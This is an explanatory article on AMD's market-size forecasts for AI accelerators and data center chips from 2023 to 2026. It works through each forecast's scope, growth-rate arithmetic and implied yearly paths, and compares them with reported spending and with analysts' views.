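# AMD's market-size forecasts for AI accelerators, 2023 to 2026, and the spending that followed

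## What a market-size forecast for AI chips measures

Since 2023, the chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) has published estimates of how much the world will spend each year on artificial intelligence chips for data centers. In June 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, estimated the market at $30 billion for that year and expected it to reach $150 billion by 2027 (insideHPC, 2023). On 12 October 2026, in a keynote at the OCP Global Summit, a conference on open data center hardware, Su forecast a market of nearly $1.5 trillion by 2030, nearly ten times her earlier forecast for 2027 (张, 2026).

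The end years of AMD's forecasts (2027, 2028 and 2030) have not arrived, so nobody can yet judge the forecasts right or wrong. One can still check whether spending so far is above or below the path a forecast implied, but the answer depends on what AMD counted and on how one estimates the values for years AMD left out.

AMD designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they carry out many simple calculations at once. It has steadily taken server CPU sales from Intel, but in AI chips it sells far less than Nvidia, the market leader. The Next Platform, a trade publication, estimated in *AMD* (2025) that the company was on course to sell about $6.2 billion of data center GPUs in 2025. Slides that AMD (2026) showed in July 2026 put the whole market for 2025 at about $200 billion, so AMD had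 roughly 3% of the market it was sizing.

### What is in the figure

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most accelerators are GPUs, and Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that AMD expects GPUs to remain the vast majority of the market in 2030. The main alternative is a custom chip, such as Google's TPU, which is designed by or for one large buyer. The industry also calls custom chips ASICs or XPUs.

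Custom chips are hard to count because the company that designs them pays suppliers to make them rather than buying them at a market price. An analyst therefore has to decide what the chips are worth and whether they belong in the market at all. The small print on AMD's June 2023 slide read "GPU, FPGA, and others" (an FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture). According to *The World Will Eat $2 Trillion In AI Servers*, The Next Platform's October 2024 analysis of AMD's forecasts, "others" may or may not have included the chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

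An accelerator needs data at high speed and gets it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package. AMD buys this memory and resells it as part of the GPU, so AMD's market figure already includes the memory's price. Adding the memory makers' HBM sales to accelerator sales would count the same dollars twice.

The figure covers accelerators for both kinds of AI work. Training makes a model; inference runs it for users. Su's account of the balance between them, as Prickett Morgan (2026), in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, relayed it, was that inference made up about 40% of the accelerator market in 2024 and half in 2025, and would reach about 60% in 2026. Training had not slowed down: Su said that its computing needs had grown fivefold every year since 2020. But a relative handful of companies train large models, while inference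 grows with everyone's use of them. The larger the share of inference, the more a chip forecast is also a forecast of how much people and businesses will use AI. (The 60% also circulates as a share of the world's AI computing capacity, which is how Futurum Group gave it. Capacity includes chips bought in earlier years, so a share of capacity need not equal a share of this year's sales.)

### A market is not a sales target

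AMD calls its estimates forecasts of the total addressable market, or TAM, which is all the yearly sales of a kind of product that are open to every seller. A sale is "addressable" if AMD could compete for it, whether or not AMD expects to win it.

Forecasts of the whole market and of AMD's own sales often appear side by side, and they can differ widely. Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023) carried both in one headline in December 2023, with a market of $45 billion for that year and AMD sales of $2 billion for 2024. AMD's expected 2024 sales were less than a twentieth of the 2023 market. In March 2026, analysts' estimates collected by Visible Alpha (2026) put AMD's data center GPU revenue at $15 billion for the year. That would be about 5% of the 2026 market, which would reach about $295 billion if it grew at the rate on AMD's July slides.

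AMD could meet or miss its own sales targets whether or not the market grew as it forecast. In November 2025, AMD set a target of more than 60% annual revenue growth in its data center business over the next three to five years. Semafor's *AMD CEO sees chip market reaching $1 trillion by 2030* (2025), published the day after the announcement, reported that AMD expected the market for data center chips to grow about 40% a year. Both could come true only if AMD took market share from other sellers, and over five years those rates would nearly double its share. AMD's sales are therefore poor evidence of whether its market forecasts were right, and testing the forecasts requires the combined sales of all sellers.

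AMD has not publicly explained in detail how it arrives at its market figures. "It is always hard to call what a TAM is," Su told analysts in November 2025, according to The Next Platform. She added that the numbers came from many discussions with customers about their computing needs. AMD lists its market estimates among its forward-looking statements, which reflect its beliefs on the day it makes them and which it accepts no general duty to update.

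### From the chip to the data center

To work, an accelerator has to be installed in a server with CPUs, ordinary memory and storage. The servers go into racks, a network joins the racks into a cluster, and the cluster needs a building, electricity and cooling. One rack of Helios, a system AMD launched in July 2026, holds 72 GPUs, 18 CPUs and three kinds of networking equipment, according to AMD's press release for the launch, *AAI 2026* (2026). A forecast can stop at any of these layers, and each layer it includes raises the total.

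The Next Platform estimated in October 2024 that accelerators make up about half the cost of the servers that hold them, and that networking adds about 20% to that cost. These estimates imply the following costs for every $100 of accelerators.

| Layer | What it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | GPUs or custom chips, with their HBM | $100 |
| Servers | CPUs, main memory, flash storage and the rest of the machine | about $200 |
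| Networked cluster | Switches, network cards and links | about $240 |
| Data center | Land, building, power and cooling | higher; outside the estimate |

The same analysis applied these ratios to AMD's forecast at the time. About $737 billion of accelerators from 2023 to 2028 became roughly $1.5 trillion of servers, $1.8 trillion with networking, and close to $2 trillion with systems software. All four totals describe the same purchases. The ratios are rough and date from 2024. In July 2026 Prickett Morgan found that the prices of CPUs, GPUs, memory, flash, switch chips and optical parts were all rising because demand exceeded supply, but they may not be rising at the same rate.

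Those price rises also affect comparisons of a single layer over time. A TAM is a sum of money, not a number of chips or an amount of computing, so it grows when buyers pay more for each chip, even if the number of chips stays the same.

Most of the confusion over AMD's numbers comes from comparing figures for different layers of the market. Su's $500 billion figure from June 2025 covered accelerators alone, as CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* pointed out, while her $1 trillion figure from November also included CPUs and networking components, so the two don't show that AMD's forecast doubled in five months. The November figure still counted only silicon, not finished systems. Nvidia's estimate for the end of the decade was three or four times as large, at $3 trillion to $4 trillion, but it covered AI infrastructure, a broader category. If infrastructure means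 networked clusters, the ratios in the table imply that accelerators account for about $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion of Nvidia's estimate; if it includes buildings and power, they account for less. The two companies may therefore disagree much less than the headlines suggest.

The broadest measure is the capital expenditure that the buyers report. The largest buyers are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Their capital expenditure covers all long-lived assets, including buildings and ordinary servers, so it will exceed their spending on accelerators in any year. The difference depends on how much they are building.

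### Growth rates and the years between

AMD usually gives a value for a base year, a value for an end year and a rate that connects them, the compound annual growth rate (CAGR). This is the constant yearly growth that would carry the first value to the second:

CAGR = (end value / base value)^(1/years) − 1

For the June 2023 forecast the base value is $30 billion in 2023 and the end value $150 billion in 2027. The market grows fivefold in four years, and the fourth root of 5 is 1.495, so the rate is 49.5% a year. AMD rounded it to 50%. (The exponent uses the number of yearly steps, which is four. Counting the calendar years from 2023 to 2027 gives five, and a wrong answer of 38%.)

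Multiplying $30 billion by the same annual growth factor, 1.495, gives about $45 billion for 2024. Repeating the step gives $67 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2026. These values are the forecast's implied path, not figures AMD published. The Next Platform, which filled in AMD's forecasts this way, warned that two endpoints and a growth rate leave the middle "a bit of a black box". The table compares the implied path, in billions of dollars, with two invented ones that start and finish at the same values.

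| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth (implied path) | 30 | 45 | 67 | 100 | 150 |
| Equal yearly steps | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| Late surge | 30 | 32 | 40 | 70 | 150 |

All three paths have a CAGR of 49.5%. Spending of $80 billion in 2025 would have been above the first path, below the second and double the third. Constant growth is the usual choice because it needs no further assumptions, but it may not be what the forecaster had in mind. In November 2025 The Next Platform expected the AI market to grow faster in the next couple of years than in the later years of AMD's forecast, and wrote that Su thought so too. If that is right, spending somewhat above the constant-growth path in 2026 would match AMD's expectations and would not show that the forecast was too low.

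The base value is also an estimate. Reuters noted that AMD put the 2023 market at $30 billion in June of that year and $45 billion in December. If AMD had kept the end value at $150 billion, the higher base alone would have cut the annual growth rate from 49.5% to 35% and raised the implied value for 2024 from $45 billion to $61 billion.

Moving the end year has the greatest effect on the headline figure. If AMD had kept its June 2023 view of growth and extended it at 49.5% a year, $150 billion in 2027 would have become $224 billion in 2028 and about $500 billion in 2030. The headline figure would have more than tripled with no change in the market expected for any given year. The figure can also rise while the expected market shrinks. In October 2024, AMD replaced its forecast of $400 billion by 2027 with one of $500 billion by 2028, and on The Next Platform's reading, the new forecast was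 lower for every year from 2024 to 2027.

This roughly divides the tenfold rise from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion into two parts. Three more years at the original growth rate account for a factor of about 3.3, and the remaining factor of 3 comes from a higher forecast for the same year. The division favors the June 2023 forecast because it assumes the original growth rate would continue after 2027. AMD said nothing then about those later years, and growth of 50% a year is much harder to sustain for seven years than for four.

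## AMD's forecasts from June 2023 to October 2025

AMD made three forecasts of the accelerator market between June 2023 and October 2024, then repeated the third for another year with small changes in wording. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. Its last column shows the growth rate calculated from each forecast's starting and ending amounts, because AMD rounded its own growth rates.

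| Date | Event | 2023 base | End value | Yearly growth AMD stated | Yearly growth between the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | Data Center and AI Technology Premiere | 30 | 150 in 2027 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 6 December 2023 | Advancing AI | 45 | 400 in 2027 | 70% | 72.7% |
| 10 October 2024 | Advancing AI 2024 | 45 | 500 in 2028 | more than 60% | 61.9% |
| 12 June 2025 | Advancing AI 2025 | 45 | more than 500 in 2028 | more than 60% | more than 61.9% |
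| October 2025 | OCP Global Summit | 45 | 500 in 2028 | 60% | 61.9% |

The rounding in AMD's stated growth rates is large enough to matter. Growth of exactly 70% a year would have taken the market from $45 billion to $376 billion in 2027, $24 billion less than AMD forecast, and growth of exactly 60% would have taken it to $472 billion in 2028. The implied paths below therefore use the endpoints rather than the stated rates.

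### June 2023: $150 billion by 2027

Su gave the first forecast in San Francisco, at an event where AMD also presented the MI300X, a GPU for generative AI. insideHPC reported the forecast's final value as $150 billion, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported it as "more than" that. Su argued that the market would grow because AI was "still very, very early" in its life cycle, and said AMD regarded AI as its most significant strategic opportunity.

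The Next Platform later judged that the FPGAs listed in the slide's small print were a negligible share of AI sales and that "others" meant mostly chips from start-ups. It was unclear from the small print whether the forecast also counted hyperscalers' custom chips, which were a big enough category to change the total. AMD clarified this only for its next forecast, so part of the increase from the first forecast to the second may come from counting more kinds of chip.

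### December 2023: $400 billion by 2027

Less than six months later, at the San Jose launch of the MI300 family, Su raised the estimate for 2023 from $30 billion to $45 billion and the estimate for 2027 from $150 billion to $400 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) gave the 2027 figure as more than $400 billion. Zafar (2023), in *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*, and Tom's Hardware both wrongly described the old forecast as a year old.

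The higher starting figure explains part of the increase. With the fivefold growth in the June forecast, a $45 billion market would have reached $225 billion in 2027. The other $175 billion of the new $400 billion forecast comes from faster growth, since AMD now expected the market to grow almost ninefold in four years.

Nvidia's results suggested that AMD's June estimate of the year's accelerator market was too low. Zafar estimated that Nvidia had sold roughly $25 billion to $29 billion of data center products so far that year. Not all of these were accelerators, but the total was close to AMD's estimate for all sellers over the full year.

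The explanations given at the time for the faster growth were general. Bajarin (2023), in *AMD Advancing AI Event*, attributed the new figure to a quicker buildout of AI infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware reported that Su said in her keynote that training and inference would both need significant investment. Neither explanation shows how AMD got from a fivefold to a ninefold increase, and financial analysts soon asked about the change.

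### What the $400 billion counted

AMD gave its fullest account of a forecast on its earnings call of 30 January 2024, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2023 Earnings Report* (2024). By then Su was describing the 2027 market as "approximately" $400 billion. Matt Ramsay, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told her he had heard a hundred versions of the question "how the heck did you come up with that number?" He asked whether it covered silicon, accelerator cards or full servers, and how many units AMD assumed.

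"I don't know how precise it is," Su replied, and she explained the growth rate instead of the total. AMD expected the number of accelerators sold to grow by a "substantial double-digit percentage" a year, and each one to cost more because it would carry more memory and use more advanced manufacturing. Su added that large customers were sharing their long-term plans with AMD, including the number and size of the training clusters they meant to build. She also expected inference to overtake training within a couple of years as more businesses adopted AI.

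This forecast is unit sales multiplied by prices, and Su gave no figure for either. Growth of 72.7% a year could come from annual unit growth of 40% and price rises of 23%, or from unit growth of 60% and price rises of 8%. Over four years, the number of accelerators would grow just under fourfold in the first case and more than sixfold in the second. Even if spending matched AMD's forecast, an outsider could not tell from that alone whether AMD had foreseen the number of chips correctly.

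Su was more definite about scope. She told Ramsay that the figure was for accelerators, which included GPUs and some ASICs. Near the end of the call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research said Su had not quite answered and asked again whether the figure included servers. "It is accelerator chips. It is not systems," Su said. She confirmed that it included custom chips, as well as memory and other parts that share a package with the GPU. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, added that memory was "a big portion".

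Those answers make it possible to test the forecast fairly exactly by adding up sales of GPUs and custom accelerators, including their packaged memory but not the servers around them. However, Su mentioned memory only in connection with GPUs, so it is unclear how AMD values a custom chip whose owner buys the memory separately.

In March 2024, after AMD's explanation, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked Hu for the basis of the forecast (LongPort, *Full Interview of Jean Hu at the 2024 Morgan Stanley TMT Conference*, 2024). He said the forecast stood out because AMD had a history of conservative views on its markets.

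Su discussed custom chips again on 9 September 2024, in an interview that AMD published as *Goldman Sachs Technology Communacopia and Technology Conference* (2024). She said the $400 billion included some custom silicon but that the "vast majority" would remain GPUs. In her view, custom chips suit narrower jobs that need less performance, and buyers who do not replace their models every 12 months. A GPU's advantage is that its owner can reprogram it when the models change. If AI models began to change more slowly, custom chips could therefore take a larger share of the same market than she expected.

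AMD's definition of the market includes custom chips, though a chip that Google designs for its own use is not obviously "addressable" by AMD. Su answered in the interview that AMD could help its customers design such chips. It already made semi-custom processors for Sony's and Microsoft's game consoles, and she thought a similar arrangement could come to data centers. On that view, a custom chip is a possible sale for AMD and belongs in the forecast. She did not put a dollar value on the custom part of the forecast.

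### October 2024: $500 billion by 2028

In the same interview Su defended the December forecast of $400 billion. She said many people had thought it was high, but after most of a year "we feel very good about that overall TAM". She reasoned that AI computing was at an early stage and that training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use) would all need more computing.

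A month later, at Advancing AI 2024 in San Francisco, Su gave a new forecast, saying the market "will grow at more than 60% annually to $500 billion in 2028". According to Fierce Sensors, she said AI demand had grown beyond expectations. She gave the same 2028 figure in AMD's press release (2024).

The slide, in AMD's *Advancing AI 2024* (2024), puts the market for "Data Center AI Accelerators" at $45 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2028, with annual growth above 60%. It does not list the kinds of chip that the label covers. The slide gives AMD as its source, whereas a chart of server CPU market share in the same presentation cites an outside firm, Mercury Research.

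Su repeated the forecast on the earnings call of 29 October 2024, comparing the $500 billion with the semiconductor industry's total sales in 2023. In StatementDog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2024 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2024), no one discusses whether the new figure included custom chips, memory or systems. The forecast probably kept the scope Su had described in January, since a wider definition should have raised the 2023 base, which AMD left at $45 billion.

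Harsh Kumar, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, said on that call that he roughly expected AMD's main competitor to sell $50 billion to $60 billion of AI GPUs in 2025 and AMD to sell another $5 billion to $10 billion, for a total of $55 billion to $70 billion. AMD's new forecast was much higher, implying $118 billion for that year. Kumar was counting only GPUs, but according to Su, GPUs were most of the market, so including custom chips would not have made up the difference.

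### Whether the October 2024 forecast was a cut

Extending AMD's December forecast to 2028 at the same growth rate gives $691 billion, compared with $500 billion in the new forecast. The Next Platform noticed the gap within about a week of the announcement and considered two interpretations of the new figure.

On the first reading, AMD still expected $400 billion in 2027 and had only added a value for 2028, so the market would grow by about 73% a year until 2027 and by 25% in 2028. On the second reading, AMD had replaced the whole forecast with a slower one, in which the market grew by about 62% every year. The Next Platform thought AMD meant the second, and calculated that this removed $156 billion of spending between 2024 and 2027 from the forecast. It said the boom might simply be settling down, but also suggested that AMD might have added the extra year to draw attention away from a downward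 revision.

The arithmetic is correct. The first two rows below show the implied paths in billions of dollars, and the third shows an invented path on which growth slows each year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total, 2024–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 forecast, constant growth | 45 | 78 | 134 | 232 | 400 | not given | 844 |
| October 2024 forecast, constant growth | 45 | 73 | 118 | 191 | 309 | 500 | 691 |
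| Invented path with slowing growth | 45 | 90 | 167 | 266 | 400 | 500 | 923 |

The October path is $153 billion lower than the December path over the four years. (Rounding the growth rates to 73% and 62% gives The Next Platform's figure of $156 billion.) The reduction grows from 6% in 2024 and 12% in 2025 to 23% in 2027, and 2027 alone accounts for $91 billion of the difference. The October path's $309 billion for 2027 is still more than double what AMD had forecast for that year in June 2023.

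AMD's lower growth rate does not show whether AMD intended a lower path to $500 billion. The Next Platform argued that the rate "would not work out" without one, but growth from $45 billion to $500 billion in five years is 61.9% a year whether the market passes through $309 billion or $400 billion in 2027.

Its other objection was that keeping $400 billion for 2027 implied a dramatic slowdown in 2028. The slowdown is abrupt only if growth stays constant until then. On the invented path, growth falls in steps from 100% in 2024 to 86%, 59%, 50% and then 25% in 2028. That path meets both of AMD's end values and has $79 billion more spending between 2024 and 2027 than the December forecast implied. The October forecast can therefore mean either less or more spending before 2028 than the December forecast, depending on the values assumed for the middle years.

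Su's public statements support both readings. If growth of "more than 60% annually" applies to every year, the forecast implies a 2027 market of no more than about $312 billion, which supports The Next Platform's reading. But Su had endorsed the $400 billion figure only a month earlier, and she cited unexpectedly strong demand when she introduced the new one. AMD would probably not have described demand that way if it had just cut its 2027 estimate by almost a quarter, unless it wanted to hide the cut, and nothing she said shows that it wanted to.

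AMD did not publish a new value for 2027, so it is unclear whether it lowered the old one. It did expect growth to slow, though the higher headline figure obscured this. Either the market would be smaller in 2027 than AMD had forecast in December, or it would grow much more slowly in 2028 than the December rate, or both.

The Next Platform's cumulative totals leave out 2028. It described $737 billion as accelerator spending from 2023 through 2028, but the yearly figures for the October forecast reach that sum by the end of 2027. Adding $500 billion for 2028 brings the total to about $1.24 trillion. The estimates of roughly $1.5 trillion for servers, or $1.8 trillion with networking, were based on the $737 billion, so they cover only five years. At the same cost ratios, six years would come to about $2.5 trillion for servers, or $3 trillion with networking.

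### The restatements of 2025

In June 2025, at Advancing AI 2025 in San Jose, Su recalled that the $500 billion forecast had seemed "a really big number" to many analysts. She then said that the number would be "even higher, exceeding $500 billion in 2028" (AMD, 2025). King (2025), in *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia’s in booming AI chip field*, noted the change from reaching $500 billion to topping it. The Week's *AMD sees AI chip market exceeding USD 500 bn by 2028* (2025) still gave a starting point of $45 billion in 2023 and growth of over 60% a year.

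Su did not say by how much the market would exceed $500 billion, so the restatement turned both the end value and the implied path into minimums.

Su's reason was inference, which she said had reached an inflection point, Fierce Sensors reported. AMD now expected inference to grow by more than 80% a year for the next few years, partly because of new uses and partly because reasoning models do much more computing before they answer. Su also expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to add the equivalent of billions of new users to the world's computing systems. She again expected GPUs to take the vast majority of the market because algorithms were changing so fast.

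Growth of 80% a year in inference would not by itself push the total past $500 billion in 2028. Su later put inference at half the accelerator market in 2025, which would be about $59 billion on the October 2024 path. At 80% a year, that would reach $344 billion in 2028. For the total to exceed $500 billion, training would have to grow from $59 billion to more than $156 billion, or by more than 38% a year, unless inference grew faster than 80%. This assumes that the 80% refers to spending. Su called inference the largest driver of AI "compute", so she may have meant the amount of computing, which can grow faster than spending when new chips do more computing per dollar.

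AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, restated the forecast again at the OCP Global Summit in October 2025. Converge Digest (2025) reported that he gave figures of $45 billion in 2023 and $500 billion by 2028, with growth of 60% a year overall and about 80% for inference. These were the October 2024 numbers without Su's "exceeding". The omission is weak evidence of a retreat, because AMD had never said how far the market would exceed $500 billion.

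## AMD's forecasts from November 2025 to October 2026

At its analyst day in New York on 11 November 2025, AMD replaced its accelerator forecast with one for all data center silicon, which Su put at $1 trillion by 2030. In July 2026 AMD again forecast the accelerator market separately, at about $1.4 trillion in 2030, and in October Su put it at nearly $1.5 trillion. The table gives these figures in billions of dollars. AMD also revised its server CPU forecast several times, and a separate table further down lists those figures.

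| Date | Market | 2025 | 2030 | Yearly growth AMD stated | Yearly growth between the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | All data center silicon | about 186 (implied) | 1,000 | about 40% | 40% |
| 23 July 2026 | Accelerators | about 200 | about 1,400 | more than 45% | 47.6% |
| 23 July 2026 | All the markets AMD sells into | 365 | about 2,000 | about 40% | 40.5% |
| 12 October 2026 | Accelerators | no new figure | nearly 1,500 | no new figure | 49.6%, from July's 2025 value |

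### November 2025: $1 trillion for all data center silicon

The new figure covered the kinds of data center chip that AMD sells. The Next Platform listed them as CPUs, GPUs with their HBM, the chips that link GPUs inside a rack, and data processing units (DPUs), which handle a server's network and storage traffic. The figure excluded finished systems, software, and most of the networking equipment between racks, which Nvidia sells. Su had said in January 2024 that AMD counted custom chips, but the list doesn't mention them, so it is unclear whether the new figure included them.

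Other outlets defined the market differently. Cherney (2025), in *AMD expects data centre market to reach $1-trillion by 2030*, wrote of the market for AMD's data center "chips and systems", and TMTPost's *AMD Forecasts 60% Surge in Data Center Revenue Within Five Years* called it the market for "AI data centers". The trillion dollars included ordinary servers and left out buildings, though a reader of the second article could easily think the opposite.

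AMD's $1 trillion forecast covered all data center silicon in 2030, while its previous $500 billion forecast covered only accelerators in 2028, so the new figure was not a doubling of the old one. Growth of 40% a year to $1 trillion in 2030 implies $510 billion for all data center silicon in 2028, almost the same as AMD's earlier forecast for accelerators alone. Server CPUs would account for about $43 billion of that at the growth rate AMD then expected, leaving $467 billion for accelerators and networking together.

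That apparent small cut depends on assuming constant growth. If accelerators reached $500 billion and CPUs $43 billion in 2028, the whole market would have to grow by at least 43% a year until 2028 and by no more than 36% a year afterwards. Su expected faster growth in the early years, so AMD could have held both forecasts at once.

AMD's November forecast of $1 trillion implied a smaller accelerator market in 2030 than its $500 billion forecast did. Extended at its own growth rate, the $500 billion forecast would have reached $1.31 trillion for accelerators that year. The $1 trillion also covered networking and server CPUs. AMD expected server CPUs to account for roughly $60 billion of it, according to Futurum Group, which left at most about $940 billion for accelerators, and less after subtracting networking.

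Su also recalled analysts telling her that the earlier forecasts seemed too high, and said AMD had turned out to be "probably closer to right than wrong" about the acceleration of AI. She thought the forecasts had started at $300 billion, then gone to $400 billion and $500 billion. This was probably just a slip, but it left out the first forecast, of $150 billion, which was the least accurate one. AMD now estimates that buyers spent about $200 billion on accelerators in 2025, more than it had first expected for 2027.

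On that estimate, Su was right about the direction, but AMD's $500 billion forecast was too low for the first two years. It implied $118 billion for 2025. The analysts who thought the forecast too high were therefore wrong about those years.

### July 2026: $1.4 trillion for accelerators

AMD again published separate figures for accelerators on 23 July 2026, at Advancing AI 2026 in San Francisco. Its slides showed the market growing from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* compared this with Su's earlier forecast of $500 billion for 2028, which dated from October 2024. A second GamesBeat article, *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*, wrongly described the $500 billion as an estimate from half a year before.

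The next table compares the two forecasts year by year, in billions of dollars. AMD's slides give values only for 2025 and 2030, so the values for the years between are implied. The values in brackets extend the older forecast beyond its end year at the same growth rate.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 forecast | 118 | 191 | 309 | 500 | (809) | (1,310) |
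| July 2026 forecast | 200 | 295 | 436 | 643 | 949 | 1,400 |
| Increase | 70% | 55% | 41% | 29% | 17% | 7% |

The whole increase comes from the higher starting value. AMD raised its value for 2025 by 70% and lowered its annual growth rate from 61.9% to 47.6%. The old 2025 value with the new growth rate would give a 2030 market of about $825 billion, while the new value with the old rate would give $2.2 trillion. AMD's headline figure nearly tripled even though it expected slower growth, and the two forecasts are almost equal for 2030.

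The November 2025 forecast is a better comparison because it and the July forecast both end in 2030. In July, AMD forecast $1.62 trillion for accelerators and server CPUs together. In November, it had forecast $1 trillion for those two plus networking, so its forecast for the two rose by at least 62% in a little over eight months. Its forecast for accelerators alone rose by at least 49%, from no more than $940 billion.

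AMD's estimate for 2025 also went up in those months, which is harder to explain because more than ten months of 2025 had already passed when AMD gave its November forecast. That forecast of about 40% annual growth to $1 trillion implies that all data center silicon was worth about $186 billion in 2025. If "about 40%" meant 37.5%, the starting value would still be only $203 billion. In July, AMD's 2025 estimate for accelerators and CPUs alone came to $226 billion. Strong sales at the end of the year could account for part of the gap. AMD may also have started to count more kinds of chip or to put a higher value on custom chips, in which case some of the apparent growth in its forecast would come from a change of definition.

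AMD's slides give neither a source nor a definition for the $1.4 trillion. Several pages of endnotes document the product claims, down to the BIOS version of the test machines, but none covers the market-size figures. AMD does cite an outside source, Mercury Research, for its share of server CPU revenue. The chart is labeled "Data Center AI Accelerator TAM" and divides the market into training and inference, but not into GPUs and custom chips. Futurum Group reports that AMD expects GPUs to remain the vast majority, which suggests that the figure still includes some custom chips. Su's answers on the January 2024 earnings call remain AMD's fullest definition of the market.

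AMD's largest figure in July was about $2 trillion in 2030. Jander (2026), in *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference*, called this the market for "AI compute", which is too narrow. AMD's press release applied it to the full range of AMD silicon, including chips for PCs, edge devices (computers that work outside data centers, such as those in shops and factories) and embedded uses such as robots. Subtracting accelerators and server CPUs leaves roughly $380 billion for everything else in 2030, up from $139 billion in 2025. Most of that remainder has little to do with the accelerator forecast. The $2 trillion figure is not a doubling of November's $1 trillion forecast, just as that forecast was not a doubling of the earlier $500 billion one.

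### AMD's reasons for the higher forecast

AMD expected so much more demand because of inference, AI agents and its customers' plans. Su told the July audience that 2026 was the first year the world would use more AI computing to run models than to train them. She estimated inference's share at 60%, up from half in 2025. If spending split the same way, inference on the implied path would rise from $100 billion in 2025 to $177 billion in 2026, and training from $100 billion to $118 billion. Inference would then account for about four-fifths of the year's growth.

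Growth of 18% in training can be consistent with Su's statement that training needs rise fivefold every year, because the two figures measure different things. AMD's chart for the fivefold claim plots the computing used to train individual models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 4, so it tracks the size of the largest training runs. Total spending on training can grow much more slowly, since new chips do more computing per dollar and only a few companies attempt the largest runs.

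AMD's main evidence for inference was the growth in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. One slide shows a 158-fold increase in monthly tokens over two years. Prickett Morgan traced Su's curve to *State of the AI Economy*, a report by the research group Exponential View, which estimated that models worldwide processed 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026. He thought the monthly total would be well past 50 quadrillion by the end of July if growth continued along that curve.

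More tokens mean more use, but chip spending rises only if use grows faster than the cost per token falls, and that cost is falling quickly. In the same presentation, AMD advertised up to 18 times lower cost per token for its new MI455X GPU than for its predecessor, the MI355X. (This was AMD's own calculation, for one model at hourly cloud prices.) At the full 18-fold saving, buyers could process 18 times as many tokens for the same money. AMD's forecast depends on use growing faster than the cost per token falls until 2030, but its slides give no estimate of either rate. Prickett Morgan raised the simpler possibility that the industry will build the capacity and not find the users for it, though he added that demand was ahead of supply so far.

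AMD expects agents to keep demand ahead. A chatbot typically answers a request with one run of a model. An agent breaks the request into steps. For each step, it may call the model again, start further agents or use a tool such as a web browser, then feed the result into the next step. AMD's slides show this as a loop in which every stage creates more work. A request to an agent can therefore need many times the computing of a chatbot's answer. The multiple is uncertain, and the forecast is very sensitive to it.

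The customers' plans are firmer evidence, at least for the near term. After AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, spoke at a Bank of America conference in June 2026, Stocktwits' *AMD CFO Says Agentic AI Is Driving 'Tremendous' CPU Demand* reported that OpenAI's and Meta's forecasts for 2027 were above AMD's original plan. The day before the July event, AMD and Anthropic announced a partnership to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. (Builders of AI data centers now measure orders by the electricity the hardware will draw.) OpenAI expected to switch on its first Helios racks in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up deployment through 2027.

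AMD can learn a good deal about 2027 from these commitments but much less about 2030, when spending on the implied path would be more than three times as high as in 2027. The commitments also cover only AMD's chips, which are a small part of what the world buys. To estimate a world total from them, AMD has to assume that sales of other companies' chips will grow similarly, or has to know more about orders for Nvidia's and Google's chips than it has published.

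Su seemed more certain that the market would grow than of how much it would grow. "No matter what, it's up and to the right," she told reporters after the July event. According to Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs*, she also said that AI was in "the very early innings", much as she had when introducing the $150 billion forecast three years earlier. The research firm TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* called the $1.4 trillion figure "a best-case scenario", even though TBR expects AMD to take market share from Nvidia.

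### The server CPU forecast

AMD changed its server CPU forecast even more than its accelerator forecast. The figures below are for 2030, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Server CPUs in 2030 | Yearly growth AMD stated |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 60 | about 18% |
| 5 May 2026 | more than 120 | more than 35% |
| 23 July 2026 | about 220 | more than 50% |
| 12 October 2026 | more than 200 | about 50% |

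In November 2025 AMD expected a modest recovery in sales of CPUs for ordinary servers. The Next Platform wrote that these sales had been falling but rose in 2025 because owners were replacing very old machines. AMD expected the market for CPUs in AI servers to grow from about $8 billion in 2025 to about $30 billion in 2030, roughly half of the total CPU market it forecast at the time.

AMD announced the first increase with its quarterly results in May, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD’s AI Juggernaut* (2026) reported. AMD attributed the increase to agents. An agent's model runs on accelerators, but the code it writes and the tools it calls run mostly on CPUs. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* argued that this work would need new racks of CPU servers next to the GPU racks, rather than just a few more CPUs in each GPU server. By July AMD had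 put these servers in their own category, "sandboxes", in which agents can run code in isolation. If AMD's expectations for ordinary and AI servers had not changed since November, sandboxes would account for about $160 billion of the $220 billion.

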